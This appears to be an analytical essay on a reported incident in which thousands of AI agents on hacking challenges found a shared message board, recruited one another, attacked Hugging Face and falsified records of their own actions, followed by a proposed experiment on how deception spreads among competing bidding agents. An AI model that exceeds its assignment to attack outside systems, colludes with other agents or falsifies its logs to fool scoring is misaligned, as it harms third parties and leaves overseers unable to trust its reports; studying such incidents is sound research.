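In another incident that month, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking challenges called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and the other 5 per cent were GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the 1,200 agents were not all copies of one model, differences in weights could partly explain which of them joined the attack.

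The two models may have differed in how readily they joined the attack. A search for agents that had used the message board found 1,074 runs of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol supplied 5 per cent of 700 attackers, about 35 of its agents joined, or 29 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent of the research model's agents. This comparison is rough because the figures are rounded and Sol's agents may have been active at different times.

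Whether an agent joined the attack depended largely on timing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were active during it, over 90 per cent joined. Many of the 500 that never took part had probably finished or not yet arrived, so the overall figure of 700 participants out of 1,200 agents doesn't show that a population of copies split into attackers and abstainers. At least one agent did decline after concluding that the activity was malicious.

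According to METR, the trouble began with tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the challenges had this flaw, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. This fits the idea that cheating is a fallback. However, the 1,200 agents are a selected group, because only those that searched widely were likely to find the board. To measure the effect of an impossible task, researchers would have to compare all the agents that received one with all those that didn't, including the many that never reached the board.

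Agents also joined the attack because other agents asked them to. They recognised that it was outside their assignment, but reasoned that it would help the group's research into cheating. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task, and recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. Recruiters also told some agents that they had no score left to lose, because those agents had already seen an answer that they believed would disqualify them. These agents resemble animals that take risks because their prospects are poor, except that the agents took the risk to benefit others.

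Breaking into Hugging Face was mostly cheating, since the agents were trying to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents also engaged in deception by falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 20 per cent expressed interest in altering these records, and about 7 per cent of the runs contained falsified entries. The falsifications that METR found were all small trials. In the cases METR examined, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer rather than people. That scorer did not exist, since OpenAI wasn't checking the records for this purpose. An agent's decision to deceive depends on what it believes about its circumstances, and these agents' beliefs were wrong.

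### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

Ying and colleagues describe deception in their bidding contests as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population uses it. Their experiment can't establish this because each agent revised its instructions only once, successful agents left no copies, and the researchers didn't test whether a few honest bidders could spread among deceivers. Agents that adopt what worked last time may all end up deceiving even if each would have earned more in an honest population.

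No study seems to have varied the ability of honest and deceptive agents while they competed and multiplied. The bidding contests would be a good place to start, because each agent's private profile already sets what it can deliver. Researchers could give strong and weak profiles to three kinds of agent: one that never deceives, one that always does, and one that decides after seeing its profile and its rival. After each round, they would add copies of the winners and remove copies of the losers.

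If the flexible agents took over and deceived only when they had weak profiles, deception would be the best of a bad job. If they deceived mainly with strong profiles, they would be more like the bluegill yearlings that become cuckolders. Researchers could also start some populations with 5 per cent deceivers and others with 50 per cent, to see whether both moved towards the same mixture. For that test, the client would have to remember being misled and trust bidders less afterwards, because otherwise nothing would make deception less profitable as it became more common.
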